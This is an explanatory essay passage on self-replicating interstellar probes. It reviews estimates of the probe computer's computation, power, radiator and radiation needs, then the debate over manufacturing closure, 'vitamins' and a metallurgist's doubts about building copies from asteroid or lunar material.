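Hein allowed the computer 100 megawatts of electricity. Solar cells that deliver one kilowatt per kilogram would weigh 100 tonnes. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and radiators that get rid of one kilowatt per kilogram would weigh another 100 tonnes. Everything else on the probe, at half the mass of the computer, adds 20 tonnes. Hein's table gives the total as 260,000 tonnes, but he must have meant kilograms. Hein and Baxter corrected it to 260 tonnes in 2018.

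| Input | Hein's value | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computation needed | 10²⁰ operations per second | None: an estimate of what the task requires |
| Computing per kilogram | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second | Current constraint, projected to 2050 |
| Electricity | 100 MW | Current constraint, projected |
| Solar cells | 1 kW per kg | Current constraint; needing a star nearby is a design limit |
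| Radiators | 1 kW per kg | Physical limit on heat per square metre at a given temperature; current constraint on mass per square metre |
| Other equipment | Half the computer's mass | None: a rule of thumb |

The computer's electricity needs matter most, because they determine 200 of the probe's 260 tonnes. Hein thought the computer might need anything from one megawatt to 100 gigawatts, depending on how long computers keep improving. If his other inputs stay the same, the probe would weigh 62 tonnes at the low figure and about 200,000 tonnes at the high one.

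Hein's choice of 100 megawatts implies $10^{12}$ operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that came out in 2022, does slightly better in 16-bit arithmetic, with about $10^{15}$ operations per second for 700 watts. It does much worse in the 64-bit arithmetic normally used to rate supercomputers such as MareNostrum. AI models mostly run at 16 bits or fewer, so for them, chips reached Hein's projected efficiency decades earlier than he projected.

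The solar figure, by contrast, is too high. Hein described it as current technology, but complete solar arrays on spacecraft near the Earth deliver about 100 to 150 watts per kilogram. A probe can make up some of the difference by moving closer to its star, since halving the distance quadruples the sunlight. Hein planned for this, with a shield to keep the star's heat off the computer.

### How much computation the task needs

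The first input is the least certain. For his figure of $10^{20}$ operations per second, Hein cites a 2008 study of brain simulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute, but the study's tables of processing demands do not contain that number. They give $10^{18}$ for simulating the brain as a network of nerve cells that send each other signals, and $10^{22}$ for a more detailed simulation that splits the cells into $10^{15}$ compartments and tracks the electrical state of each. Hein's figure is midway between these on a logarithmic scale. Sandberg and Bostrom also collected other people's estimates of the brain's capacity, which range from about $10^{12}$ to $10^{28}$.

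A probe's computer needs to do the tasks a brain does, without necessarily reproducing the brain's biology. Carlsmith (2020) estimated the computation required in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, after consulting more than 30 experts and comparing four methods. He relied most on a method that counts signals between nerve cells. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ connections between these cells, each carrying 0.1 to 1 signals per second, and he allowed 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal. Multiplying these gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ is enough, and saw less than a 10 per cent chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. He stressed that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

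The computer scientist Tim Dettmers estimated $10^{21}$, called even that an underestimate, and concluded that such a machine is out of reach this century. A reply, *Comments on The Singularity is Nowhere Near*, treats the question as open because today's most brain-like programs are weak evidence of how much computing power better ones would need. One reader added that a brain has to run on 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, so much of its complexity may come from those limits and have little to do with intelligence.

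If Hein's other inputs stay the same, the mass of the probe is proportional to the computation:

| Operations per second | Basis | Power | Mass of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith: more likely than not enough | 1 kW | 2.6 kg |
| 10¹⁸ | Simulated network of nerve cells | 1 MW | 2.6 tonnes |
| 10²⁰ | Hein | 100 MW | 260 tonnes |
| 10²¹ | Dettmers | 1 GW | 2,600 tonnes |
| 10²² | Simulated electrical state of nerve cells | 10 GW | 26,000 tonnes |

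With Carlsmith's figure, the computer weighs 400 grams, the solar cells and radiators weigh a kilogram each, and 200 grams are left for everything else. A real probe would weigh more, because a telescope, a dust shield and an antenna that can reach the Earth do not shrink with the computer. But the computer would no longer determine the probe's size. The Initiative for Interstellar Studies' *von Neumann AI Probe* page still gives a mass of dozens to hundreds of tonnes for the 2050s, which is reasonable only if the probe needs roughly $10^{20}$ operations per second.

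Hein and Baxter assumed that an AI of human level or above would use as much energy as a simulated brain, because simulating a brain is one possible way to make such an AI. Hein's earlier paper listed three alternatives: specialised software, an AI designed from scratch, and a group of programs that work together. No one knows how much power the last two would need. Hein and Baxter expected an Explorer, which follows a fixed science programme, to need less than the dozens to hundreds of megawatts they allowed for the other types.

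Some desktop computers already nominally reach Carlsmith's figure. Nvidia's DGX Spark, which went on sale in October 2025, weighs 1.2 kilograms. Nvidia rates it at $10^{15}$ operations per second, though only in 4-bit arithmetic and under favourable conditions. It can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a language model that writes programs and solves hard mathematics problems, but the model running on this computer cannot do everything a person can. This may be because $10^{15}$ operations per second are too few or because the software is not good enough.

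Carlsmith warned that the right software may be very hard to create. He also left aside memory and how fast a computer can move data, but too little memory or slow data transfer can leave a fast processor idle. The DGX Spark has 128 gigabytes of memory, about 1/800 of the 100 terabytes that Armstrong and Sandberg allowed for the connections of a human brain.

Making the software also takes far more computation than running it. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an image-recognition network needs about $10^{10}$ operations to classify a picture, but training it took about $10^{19}$. A probe's builders could do this training at home and, as Hein and Baxter point out, could send the probe improved software by radio. A probe at Alpha Centauri might then run software only four years old on hardware several decades old.

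A Philosopher, the type of probe that devises its own research, would also have to learn from what it finds without waiting for instructions from Earth. Hein and Baxter suggested using a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will improve its results. The Gödel machine is a mathematical ideal, and nobody knows how long its search for useful proofs would take, so it can't be used to estimate the hardware a Philosopher would need.

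### What physics allows

One of the physical limits that Hein used for other civilisations' probes comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ releases at least

$$E = k T \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. Hein gives the value as $2.87 \times 10^{-23}$ joules, which is correct at about 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space. At room temperature the minimum is a hundred times higher.

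Even so, Landauer's limit leaves enormous room for improvement. Suppose each operation erases roughly a thousand bits. A computer at the limit and at room temperature could then perform $10^{20}$ operations per second on about 300 watts, compared with Hein's 100 megawatts. The limit also applies only to erasing. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything along the way, and then undo its steps. The limit therefore depends on a computer's design, though no one has built a useful computer that escapes it.

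Refrigeration would cancel the hundredfold energy saving from running the computer at 3 kelvin rather than 300, because even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 kelvin to a radiator at 300 kelvin. Without a refrigerator, the radiator must also be at 3 kelvin, and each square metre then gets rid of less than two millionths of a watt because space is nearly as warm.

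Hein also used a bound that Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin published in 1998. A system with average energy $E$ above its lowest possible energy can pass through at most

$$\frac{4E}{h}$$

distinct states per second, where $h$ is Planck's constant. This comes to $6 \times 10^{33}$ for each joule. Hein concluded that a spacecraft using one watt could do the work of billions of human brains. But the joules in this formula are energy that is present in the computer, and a watt measures how fast the computer uses energy up. A computer could hold a joule for a thousand years without consuming it. The bound therefore limits how fast a computer can run and gives no information about its efficiency. For an ordinary computer at room temperature, the relevant bound on one watt is Landauer's, which allows $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bit erasures per second, some 17 trillion times fewer than the number Hein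 used.

The human brain is better evidence of what a small power supply can do. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on 20 to 25 watts, so physics allows human-level thought at that mass and power, however many operations the brain performs. If a probe's computer matched the brain's mass and power, Hein's method would give a total of about 2.2 kilograms, including 25 grams each for solar cells and radiators. However, a brain works inside a body that feeds it, keeps it at the right temperature and constantly renews its material. The brain's example doesn't prove that people can make a chip this efficient, or that any machine so compact would survive a flight to another star.

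The brain's power supply also sets a rough upper limit on the computation needed. At body temperature, 25 watts can power at most about $8 \times 10^{21}$ bit erasures per second. Carlsmith used this kind of argument as one of his four methods. He thought it unlikely that the task needs more computation than this, but he did not consider the argument conclusive, because a computer might need several operations to imitate one step in the brain.

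### Radiating the heat

Unless the computer erases almost nothing, it will produce heat. With no air or water around it to carry the heat away, the probe must radiate it, at a rate of

$$P = \varepsilon \sigma A \left(T^4 - T_0^4\right)$$

Here $A$ is the radiating area, $T$ its temperature and $T_0$ the temperature of the surroundings. The constant $\sigma$ is $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and $\varepsilon$ is close to 1 for a good black surface.

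A black panel at 300 kelvin that faces empty space on both sides radiates about 920 watts per square metre. To radiate Hein's 100 megawatts, the panel would have to be a square 330 metres on each side. A panel at 600 kelvin would need only a sixteenth of the area, but silicon chips generally stop working reliably around 400 kelvin.

A heat pump could keep the chips cool and the radiator hot. An ideal pump that raises heat from 350 to 700 kelvin uses one joule of work for each joule it moves, which doubles both the electricity the probe needs and the heat the radiator must shed. The hotter radiator still needs only an eighth of the area. In Hein's estimate, this would save 87.5 tonnes of radiators, if their mass is proportional to their area, but add 100 tonnes of solar cells.

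Hein did not state a temperature for his radiators, but one of the studies he cites for them concerns high-temperature radiators for space propulsion. If a radiator panel sheds one kilowatt of heat per kilogram at 800 kelvin, it sheds only about 37 watts per kilogram at 350 kelvin. Hein's probe would then need about 2,700 tonnes of radiators, more than ten times its estimated total mass. The version with Carlsmith's figure would need 27 kilograms of radiators and would still be a small spacecraft.

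Hein also assumed a compact computer, so that signals inside it travel only a short way. This concentrates the heat, which pipes must then carry to the radiators. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) instead proposes spreading the computer across panels that each combine solar cells, chips and a radiator, with copper cables linking units half a metre apart. This could save much of the mass of pipes and pumps, so Hein's compact layout is a design choice. The total area still has to satisfy the formula.

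### Computers that fly now

According to Hein, spacecraft computers in 2016 were about a hundred times slower than ordinary processors. The main processor of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, runs at 200 megahertz and derives from a chip that Apple sold in desktop computers in 1997.

One reason for the lag is radiation. The total dose slowly degrades chips, and a single particle can flip a bit or cause a short circuit. Manufacturers can harden chips against both, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) notes that hardening is expensive, reduces performance and is available only in manufacturing technology several generations old. The market for hardened chips is also small, and mission planners choose parts years before launch and prefer ones that have flown before. These are mostly current constraints, and planners can relax them if they accept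 more risk. For example, Perseverance's small helicopter, Ingenuity, used a mobile-phone processor and made 72 flights in nearly three years, though its designers had planned five.

Google has tested whether its AI chips, called TPUs, could work in orbit without being hardened against radiation, as part of Project Suncatcher, its plan for solar-powered data centres in space. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025) reports exposing a working TPU and its memory to a proton beam. In the planned orbit, chips behind shielding equivalent to ten millimetres of aluminium would receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 over a satellite's five-year life. The memory was the most sensitive part and began behaving irregularly at about 2,000 rad. No chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rad.

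At 150 rad a year, the first dose would take 13 years to build up and the second a century. The dose in deep space could well be lower, since it comes mostly from cosmic rays rather than particles trapped by the Earth's magnetic field. The Curiosity rover measured less than 20 rad a year on its way to Mars, though the rate is higher between the stars, where the Sun's magnetic field gives no protection. A commercial chip may therefore survive the total dose on a flight of several decades. But cosmic rays include heavy nuclei such as iron, which do far more damage along their tracks than protons do, and Google's test did not include these nuclei. A short test in a beam also cannot show how solder, connectors and insulation age over forty years.

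A commercial AI chip has since worked in orbit. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying an H100, whose rated speed meets Carlsmith's figure of $10^{15}$ operations per second. It was the first H100 in space, and according to *Space-CIM* (2026) it trained nanoGPT, a small language model. Google has also launched a test satellite, according to Space.com's *The heart of Starmind*. Both companies' satellites are designed for use near the Earth, whose magnetic field deflects many cosmic rays, and a year or two of operation there is weak evidence that a chip would last for decades in interstellar space.

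On 1 December 2026 Nvidia announced a much larger machine, Kyber Galaxy, a rack of 72 of its newest AI chips for the Starmind satellites that SpaceX plans to start launching in 2027. International Business Times' *Nvidia and SpaceX Unveil Kyber Galaxy, a Half-Ton AI Supercomputer* (2026) gives its weight as about 500 kilograms. If it performs like the ground version, which Nvidia rates at $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, it will provide about $7 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second per kilogram. That is nearly three times what Hein expected by 2050, though in 64-bit arithmetic the same chips are hundreds of times slower and fall far short of his figure.

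Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs* reports critics' objection that space traps heat. A vacuum does insulate, but large enough radiators can shed the heat. A rack of this kind draws roughly 200 kilowatts, which a two-sided panel of about 120 square metres could radiate at 350 kelvin.

American regulators have approved a million Starmind satellites. If SpaceX launched even a small part of them, it would create a mass market for radiation-tolerant chips and so remove one cause of the lag. But unlike a satellite operator in low orbit, a probe's builders cannot replace a craft that fails. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) calls the reliability of commercial chips in space uncertain and recommends several layers of protection: memory that corrects its own errors, separate processors that repeat critical calculations, frequent saving of progress, and checks on whether outputs make sense.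 These measures work well against temporary errors, but a worn-out chip needs a replacement. Hein imagined carrying spare parts and robots to fit them, which would add to his 260 tonnes unless the 20 tonnes for other equipment includes them. He and Baxter would also switch the computer off between the stars, where it has no sunlight to run on. That avoids some kinds of radiation damage, but a cosmic ray can still destroy an unpowered circuit.

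AI has begun to plan the movements of a machine on another planet. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes Perseverance's drives of 210 and 246 metres in December 2025. Anthropic's AI model Claude studied orbital images and slope data, identified boulders and sand ripples, and chose a route with waypoints. Human planners had done this job for 28 years. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach the rover, so nobody on Earth can steer it directly.

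The drives show that a general-purpose AI model can do part of an Explorer's work on real terrain. But Claude did the planning on Earth, and engineers ran its commands through a simulated rover and checked more than 500,000 variables before sending them. At Alpha Centauri the model would have to run on the probe's computer and catch its own mistakes, and neither drive tested whether it could.

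## Whether a machine can build a full copy of itself

Besides a capable computer, a self-replicating probe needs a way to turn rock, ice and sunlight into a second probe with a computer of its own. Nobody has built a machine that comes close to doing this, and engineers disagree about how far off one is. Ellery (2022) argued in *Self-replicating probes are imminent* that people are already developing the technology, partly on the grounds that his group at Carleton University in Canada can print much of an electric motor. Marinko (2026) objected in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* that optimists usually cover the hardest part of the job in a single sentence, in which the probe "mines local material and builds a copy". Both accept that physics allows such a machine.

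### Closure and vitamins

People once argued that a machine could not copy itself even in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report on a 1980 NASA summer study, lists several of these arguments. One is that machines can make only machines simpler than themselves, just as an assembly line can build cars but no number of cars can build an assembly line. Another is that a machine needs a description of itself to make a copy. Because the description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of itself, and so on without end. Von Neumann's scheme avoids this regress because the old machine builds the new one and then copies the description without interpreting it.

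In von Neumann's informal version of a self-copying machine, the machine moves through a "sea" of finished parts and only has to pick out the right ones and join them. If the parts are finished enough, copying becomes trivial. The NASA team imagined a robot that copies itself by plugging a fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete. A claim that a machine can copy itself therefore means little without a list of what the machine receives from outside.

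Closure is the share of its own parts, by mass, that a replicating machine can make. Engineers call the remaining parts "vitamins", after the substances that a body needs in small amounts but cannot produce. The National Space Society gives figures for a space factory that would use mostly lunar material. Of its 150,000 tons of input, 4,900 would come from Earth, including 3,500 tons of parts for klystrons (tubes that produce microwaves), 420 tons of insulating Kapton tape, and 21 tons of dopants, the traces of other elements that make silicon useful in electronics.

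If a machine of mass $M$ has closure $c$, each copy needs vitamins with a mass of $(1-c)M$, so a stock of mass $S$ is enough for

$$n = \frac{S}{(1-c)M}$$

copies. For a 100-tonne machine that arrives with 40 tonnes of vitamins, this gives:

| Closure | Vitamins per copy | Copies in all |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 tonnes | 1 |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 4 |
| 96% | 4 tonnes | 10 |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 40 |
| 99.9% | 100 kg | 400 |
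| 100% | none | no limit |

The last column counts all the descendants of the first machine, because they share its stock. Raising closure from 96 to 99.9 per cent multiplies the number of copies by 40, but a population that keeps doubling reaches the higher number after about five more doublings.

Filling the galaxy takes many more doublings than that. Ellery calculates that after 24 generations, with two offspring per probe, the probes would number 424 billion. If each needed 4 tonnes of vitamins, the senders would have to supply 1.7 trillion tonnes. Even one gram each would come to 424,000 tonnes. Tipler's argument that the senders pay for only a few probes therefore requires full or very nearly full closure.

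By the definition in *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a factory has full closure only if it can make every one of its parts and also every tool needed to make them. Adding a machine to produce a missing part can create new gaps, because that machine has parts too. In a companion paper to the NASA study, Freitas and Zachary (1981) give the condition for this process to end. Suppose that a factory starts with $n_0$ parts and that making each part requires, on average, $r$ new ones. The complete factory then has

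$$n_0\,(1 + r + r^2 + \dots) = \frac{n_0}{1-r}$$

parts, provided that $r$ is less than 1. With $r = 0.5$ the factory doubles in size, and with $r = 0.99$ it grows a hundredfold. If $r$ is 1 or more, the list never ends. Freitas and Zachary point out that the Earth's industry as a whole has closure, since the machines that make all other machines are themselves among the machines it makes. But they add that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

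### The lunar factory and the interstellar seed

The NASA team designed a factory that would grow on the Moon from a 100-tonne seed. Robots would first melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to make basalt slabs for a floor 120 metres across, which would sit under a canopy of solar cells. Other robots would dig soil and bring it to a chemical plant, which would extract the useful elements with hydrofluoric acid. The factory would then cast and cut parts from basalt, aluminium, magnesium, iron and steel, make its own electronics, and assemble everything into new machinery.

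Freitas and Zachary chose a mass of 100 tonnes for the seed because NASA could foresee landing that much, roughly the payload of four Apollo missions. It also lay between earlier estimates for partly self-replicating lunar factories, which ranged from 15 to 107 tonnes, and a figure of 433 tonnes for an interstellar seed. Several of the machines could not be made much smaller without a new design. For instance, the smallest practical acid plant weighs about a tonne, and the seed needs two plants of 1.25 tonnes. They chose one year as a trial value for the time the seed would take to make its own mass in new parts, and they called all their figures crude.

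Freitas and Zachary aimed for full closure in their design for this factory. They took the range of 90 to 96 per cent from earlier studies of space factories that do not copy themselves, but people often misattribute it to this factory, as Marinko does. The NASA team argued that lunar soil contains every element the seed needs, but it did not compile the complete inventory, down to the screws and washers, required to prove that the seed could make every part.

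The team could calculate how much soil the seed would have to process. If an element makes up a fraction $O$ of the finished machine and a fraction $I$ of the soil, and the plant recovers a fraction $E$ of it, then each kilogram of machine requires

$$R = \frac{O}{E\,I}$$

kilograms of soil. Take a machine that is one per cent copper and a plant that recovers half of what it digs up. Lunar soil contains only about ten parts per million of copper, so $R$ is 2,000, and a 100-tonne copy would require 200,000 tonnes of soil. If the designers used aluminium for the wiring instead, at about a tenth of the soil, 20 tonnes would be enough. Copper's scarcity on the Moon is a fact of nature, but it limits only designs that need a lot of copper.

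One of the seed's requirements, storing a full description of itself, has since become easy to meet. The team estimated that the description would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

The interstellar seed comes from a design that Freitas published in 1980. He put a self-copying factory on an enlarged version of Daedalus, a fusion starship that the British Interplanetary Society had designed in the 1970s. Freitas and Zachary give the factory's mass as 433 tonnes, Ellery gives 450, and Armstrong and Sandberg round it up to 500. Ellery lists 13 kinds of equipment, including excavators, chemical processors, assembly robots, repair robots, and balloons and tankers to collect fusion fuel from a giant planet. In most accounts of the design, the seed takes about 500 years to grow into a full factory and build the next probe.

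Unlike the factories behind the 90 to 96 per cent figure, this one would receive no deliveries, so it would have to make every component on site, including its computers. Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, object that Freitas gave no concrete system architecture to show that it could. Ellery thinks modern technology would simplify the equipment, because 3D printers could both make and assemble parts, and making parts only as needed would eliminate the warehouse. Freitas's figure of several hundred tonnes therefore depends partly on how factories worked in 1980. But the true figure could also be much larger, since nobody has drawn up the full list of parts.

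### A small probe and a printed motor

Borgue and Hein asked how much of itself a probe could copy with current technology. They designed one that would mine asteroids within the solar system and have a mass of under 100 kilograms, not counting the stock of parts it could not make itself. A robotic arm would scoop up metal powder, and the probe would mix it with an organic binder to make a kind of metal clay. A five-kilogram printer would shape the clay into parts, which the probe would bake and the arm would assemble. The probe would bring its computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, lasers and wiring from Earth. Printers that can make electronics exist, but they weigh more than 100 kilograms and are very hard to copy.

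Borgue and Hein calculate that each copy would contain 47 kilograms of local material and 23 kilograms of vitamins, which they round to 70 per cent closure. The true figure is probably lower, because the 47 kilograms include the whole mass of the printer and the mining equipment, even though they list the wiring and electrical parts of both among the things the probe must bring.

Almost all of the 47 kilograms is also machinery for mining and copying, which an ordinary probe would not carry. Borgue and Hein compare their design with an ordinary 25-kilogram probe that does the same exploring. Each copy therefore saves launching only about two kilograms, or $28,000 at their assumed launch cost, and these savings must cover the extra cost of launching the heavier first probe. They estimate that the design becomes cheaper after about 17 copies, though the exact masses in their table give 23.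 At 75 per cent closure, they expect it to take seven.

Borgue and Hein blamed the low closure on three immature technologies: 3D printing in weightlessness, asteroid mining, and above all AI, which they thought could not yet run a large factory without people. AI has advanced the most of the three since 2020, though neither the mathematics tests nor the planned Mars drives shows that it can keep a factory working. Borgue and Hein also expected that builders could launch such a probe within ten years, but nobody has launched one yet.

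Ellery tries to avoid most of the vitamins by choosing simpler parts. A drill, a robot arm and a machine tool are all arrangements of electric motors and a controller, so he argues that a machine that can print motors and electronics can print almost any machine. His group has printed a working motor, although its coils were wound separately and people had to help assemble it. The group has also used a printed motor and gears to fold up a pair of hinged panels. As a step towards printing insulated wiring, it has deposited molten aluminium onto silicone plastic.

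Ellery proposes building the electronics from vacuum tubes instead of silicon chips. Tubes need only a few materials, such as nickel, tungsten, glass and an iron-nickel-cobalt alloy, and less demanding manufacturing conditions than chips, but they are bulky. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors. If each were a tube that weighed a gram and used a tenth of a watt, the processor would weigh 80,000 tonnes and need eight gigawatts. Ellery would reduce the number of tubes by building neural networks from analogue circuits, which represent numbers directly as voltages. Such circuits may be enough to control a printer or a drill, but it's hard to see how they could replace the chips that run a modern AI model. His group had also not yet printed a tube in 2022. The experiments show progress on several parts, but they don't justify calling a machine that can make all of them "imminent".

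### What a metallurgist doubted

Marinko, who spent his career in metallurgy and industrial process engineering, set out his doubts on Centauri Dreams on 10 July 2026. He replied to readers' comments on 13 July in *What the Comments Taught Me* (2026). He raised obstacles at every stage from raw rock to finished chip, as well as ageing in transit, which concerns the voyage more than the copying.

#### Concentrating the ore

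Most mines on Earth use gravity, water or air to separate useful minerals from waste, and none of these is readily available on an asteroid. Electrostatic and magnetic separation might work without them, but Marinko says that nobody has shown this at industrial scale and that both methods perform badly on fine, clinging dust. Several readers answered that the factory could spin. The physics is simple, since a structure 100 metres across that turns about four times a minute produces Earth's gravity at its rim. Another reader suggested heating whole asteroids with mirrors and collecting each substance as it boils off.

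A spinning factory could also hold water in closed tanks, and many asteroids contain water. A factory on a moon would have gravity without spinning, though Borgue and Hein rejected moons for their small probe because of the fuel needed to land and take off again. The lack of gravity therefore limits the design of factories that float freely without spinning, and equipment that has been tested is currently lacking.

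Marinko had also treated carbon as scarce in space. The reader Adam Crowl pointed out that carbon-rich meteorites are 3 to 5 per cent organic material, and others mentioned comets and Saturn's moon Titan as sources. Marinko accepted the correction but replied that "availability is not accessibility", since the probe still has to extract the carbon. At 3 to 5 per cent, the probe would have to process 20 to 33 kilograms of rock per kilogram of organic material, even with perfect recovery. This is a modest burden compared with the 2,000 kilograms of lunar soil per kilogram of machine in the copper example.

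#### Furnaces and their linings

Turning metal oxides into metal means removing their oxygen, which usually takes a furnace with a heat-resistant lining. Making the lining also takes a furnace, so Marinko sees a chicken-and-egg problem. Readers proposed melting metal while a magnetic field suspends it. He conceded that this works for the metallic nickel-iron in some asteroids, but noted that a floating melt has no lining to keep its heat in. A one-tonne ball of molten iron would radiate roughly 300 kilowatts, so keeping it molten for an hour would take nearly as much energy as melting it. One reader suggested surrounding the ball with a reflective shell, which would reduce the heat loss.

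The lunar seed would have enough energy to build a copy of itself. Its nominal 1.7 megawatts would supply about 540 megajoules for each kilogram of new machinery if it ran all year, or half that if it stopped during the lunar night. Melting a kilogram of iron takes about 1.3 megajoules. Marinko agreed that energy is probably not the scarce resource and was more concerned about the quality of the metal. Specks of oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across can start cracks in a steel bearing, and he doubted that metal and molten rock would separate cleanly in weak gravity. A spinning furnace would also help separate them.

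He maintained that levitation does not solve the problem of extracting metal from oxides, which requires hot, corrosive chemicals in a container. Even the powder methods used in Sweden, which reduce iron oxide without melting it, need long, lined furnaces. Ellery's chemistry avoids part of the difficulty by using carbon monoxide to carry iron and nickel away as a gas and then release them as pure metal, below 200 degrees Celsius. But this works only on metal that is already free of oxygen. For oxides, Ellery would use an electric current in molten calcium chloride at 900 to 1,000 degrees, which still needs a durable container.

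The first furnace can come from home with its lining in place, which makes the chicken-and-egg problem less serious. After that, each furnace has to produce more lining during its life than it uses up. Furnaces on Earth do this, and the chemical plant in the NASA design was to make linings from lunar soil. No one knows whether a small automatic furnace could do it on an asteroid. The reader Abelard Lindsey, who works in industry, guessed that the problem would take a decade or two of development, and Marinko agreed to list it as "a research task rather than a wall", which makes it a current constraint by his own account.

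#### Wires, bearings and chips

Nearly all electrical insulation is plastic made from oil and gas. Marinko considers glass, ceramic and mica too brittle and heavy, and says coating fine wire with them would require entirely different processes. Readers suggested printing wires inside ceramic, or making methane from carbon and water and then plastics in the usual way. Ellery would make silicone from silicon and simple gases. Industry already uses some wiring without plastic, including aluminium conductors insulated by a thin layer of their own oxide and cables packed with magnesium oxide powder. Plastic insulation is therefore convenient but not essential, and its absence in space is one of the weaker obstacles on Marinko's list.

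Precision bearings and sensors are harder to make, and chips are the hardest. A modern chip factory needs tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and one machine for printing the finest patterns weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the lunar seed. Lindsey shares Marinko's view of chips and hopes for a way of "building chips rather than carving them". Marinko had no better suggestion. Older kinds of chip need much less equipment. In 2021 Sam Zeloof, an American student, made one with 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, but he bought the silicon wafers and the chemicals.

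No law of physics sets a minimum weight for a chip factory, so this is also a current constraint, though a severe one. It matters less if chips are light enough to bring along, which depends on how much computation the probe needs. With Hein's figure, one probe's computer weighs 40 tonnes, as much as the whole stock of vitamins. With Carlsmith's figure, it weighs 400 grams, and the same stock could contain 100,000 of them. Marinko expects the probe to carry its computer as a vitamin.

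Alex Tolley, another reader, proposed giving up full replication. A factory ship would travel from star to star and build ordinary probes from local material until its stock of vitamins ran out. Marinko liked the idea, but said that Tolley was conceding his main point, because the stock would determine how far the expansion could go. He is right, but a ship carrying 100,000 small computers could still explore a large region before it had to stop.

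#### "They only reflect our technological capabilities"

A reader who signs as VIY accepted all of Marinko's concerns but objected that "they only reflect our technological capabilities". VIY argued that a civilisation able to send such probes would have solved these problems, and might even make missing elements out of hydrogen. VIY is largely right that the concerns reflect only our own capabilities. Marinko's obstacles come from the methods that metallurgists and chip makers use now, and he says himself that physics does not forbid replication.

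Yet Marinko also calls the obstacles "at root, thermodynamic limits", which would make them physical. Concentrating copper from ten parts per million requires at least about half a megajoule per kilogram. Separating iron from its oxide requires about 7, and aluminium about 29. These are physical limits, but they are far below the 540 megajoules per kilogram available to the lunar seed, so there is enough energy even for very inefficient processes. Marinko's request for flowsheets, which show the quantities going into and out of every step, is better justified. Ellery's list of chemical reactions is a start, but it doesn't show how much equipment a complete factory would need.

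The second half of VIY's argument assumes what it needs to prove, that advanced civilisations or advanced AIs will solve the problem of replication. Any civilisation that sends self-replicating probes has solved it, but other advanced civilisations may never solve it. An AI might find better processes faster than metallurgists have, but it would still have to test furnace linings by wearing them out, and nobody can yet estimate how many such tests it would take to get from present equipment to full closure.

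Marinko decided to try to design a virtual probe himself, under the name Project Hephaistos, with one public list of every component the probe cannot make and another of every problem he has set aside. He promised to begin with the mission and a comparison of slow and fast flights, but does not seem to have published any results by early October 2026.

### What living cells prove

The readers Henry Cordova and Elisee Reclus raised the most general objection to Marinko, which was that self-replicating systems already cover the Earth and nobody designed them. Marinko answered that a probe could not replicate the way life does. Life tolerates enormous error, loses most of its offspring and took billions of years to evolve, all in liquid water that brings the ingredients together on its own. A probe must build a specified machine to specified tolerances within decades.

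Life shows that full closure is possible. A photosynthetic bacterium can make every part of itself, including all its tools, within hours from water, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals, using sunlight for energy. Like any replicator, it needs energy and raw materials from outside, but it needs no finished parts. So no general law requires a replicator to get the last few per cent of its parts from elsewhere.

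Marinko's answer also confuses the time life took to develop with the time it takes to copy itself. Evolution needed billions of years to produce the first modern cells, but each new cell forms much faster, and engineers who can study cells don't need to repeat the whole search. He overstates the errors too. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters of DNA and copies them so accurately that only about one division in a thousand introduces a mutation. Cells are less accurate when they build proteins, getting roughly one component in several thousand wrong, but they compensate by making many copies and destroying faulty ones. A factory could do the same with its cheaper parts.

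Marinko is right that cells build full copies of themselves with a particular kind of machinery. They build soft structures in water at moderate temperatures, and no known organism can grow on a dry asteroid in a vacuum or produce a steel bearing. Life therefore does not show that a factory of furnaces, lathes and chip printers can copy itself fully at 100 tonnes, or at any other mass small enough to send to another star. It better supports designs that use cells. Tolley suggested a probe that is part organism and part machine and brings only its delicate electronics from home. Such a probe would still need a warm, wet container to grow in, and hardware to make more of those containers.

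In the discussion after his second post, Marinko added an argument about information. Researchers who mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue in 2024 collected 1.4 petabytes of images. He acknowledged that the wiring itself would take far less space, but argued that a machine must carry its whole specification, whereas an embryo starts with a few gigabytes of DNA and the rest develops as it grows. It isn't clear why only organisms could use a compact recipe. A factory also works from rules and can make a million identical screws from one drawing. Even a long specification would weigh very little if the probe stored it as densely as DNA does.

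### How quickly automated industry could double

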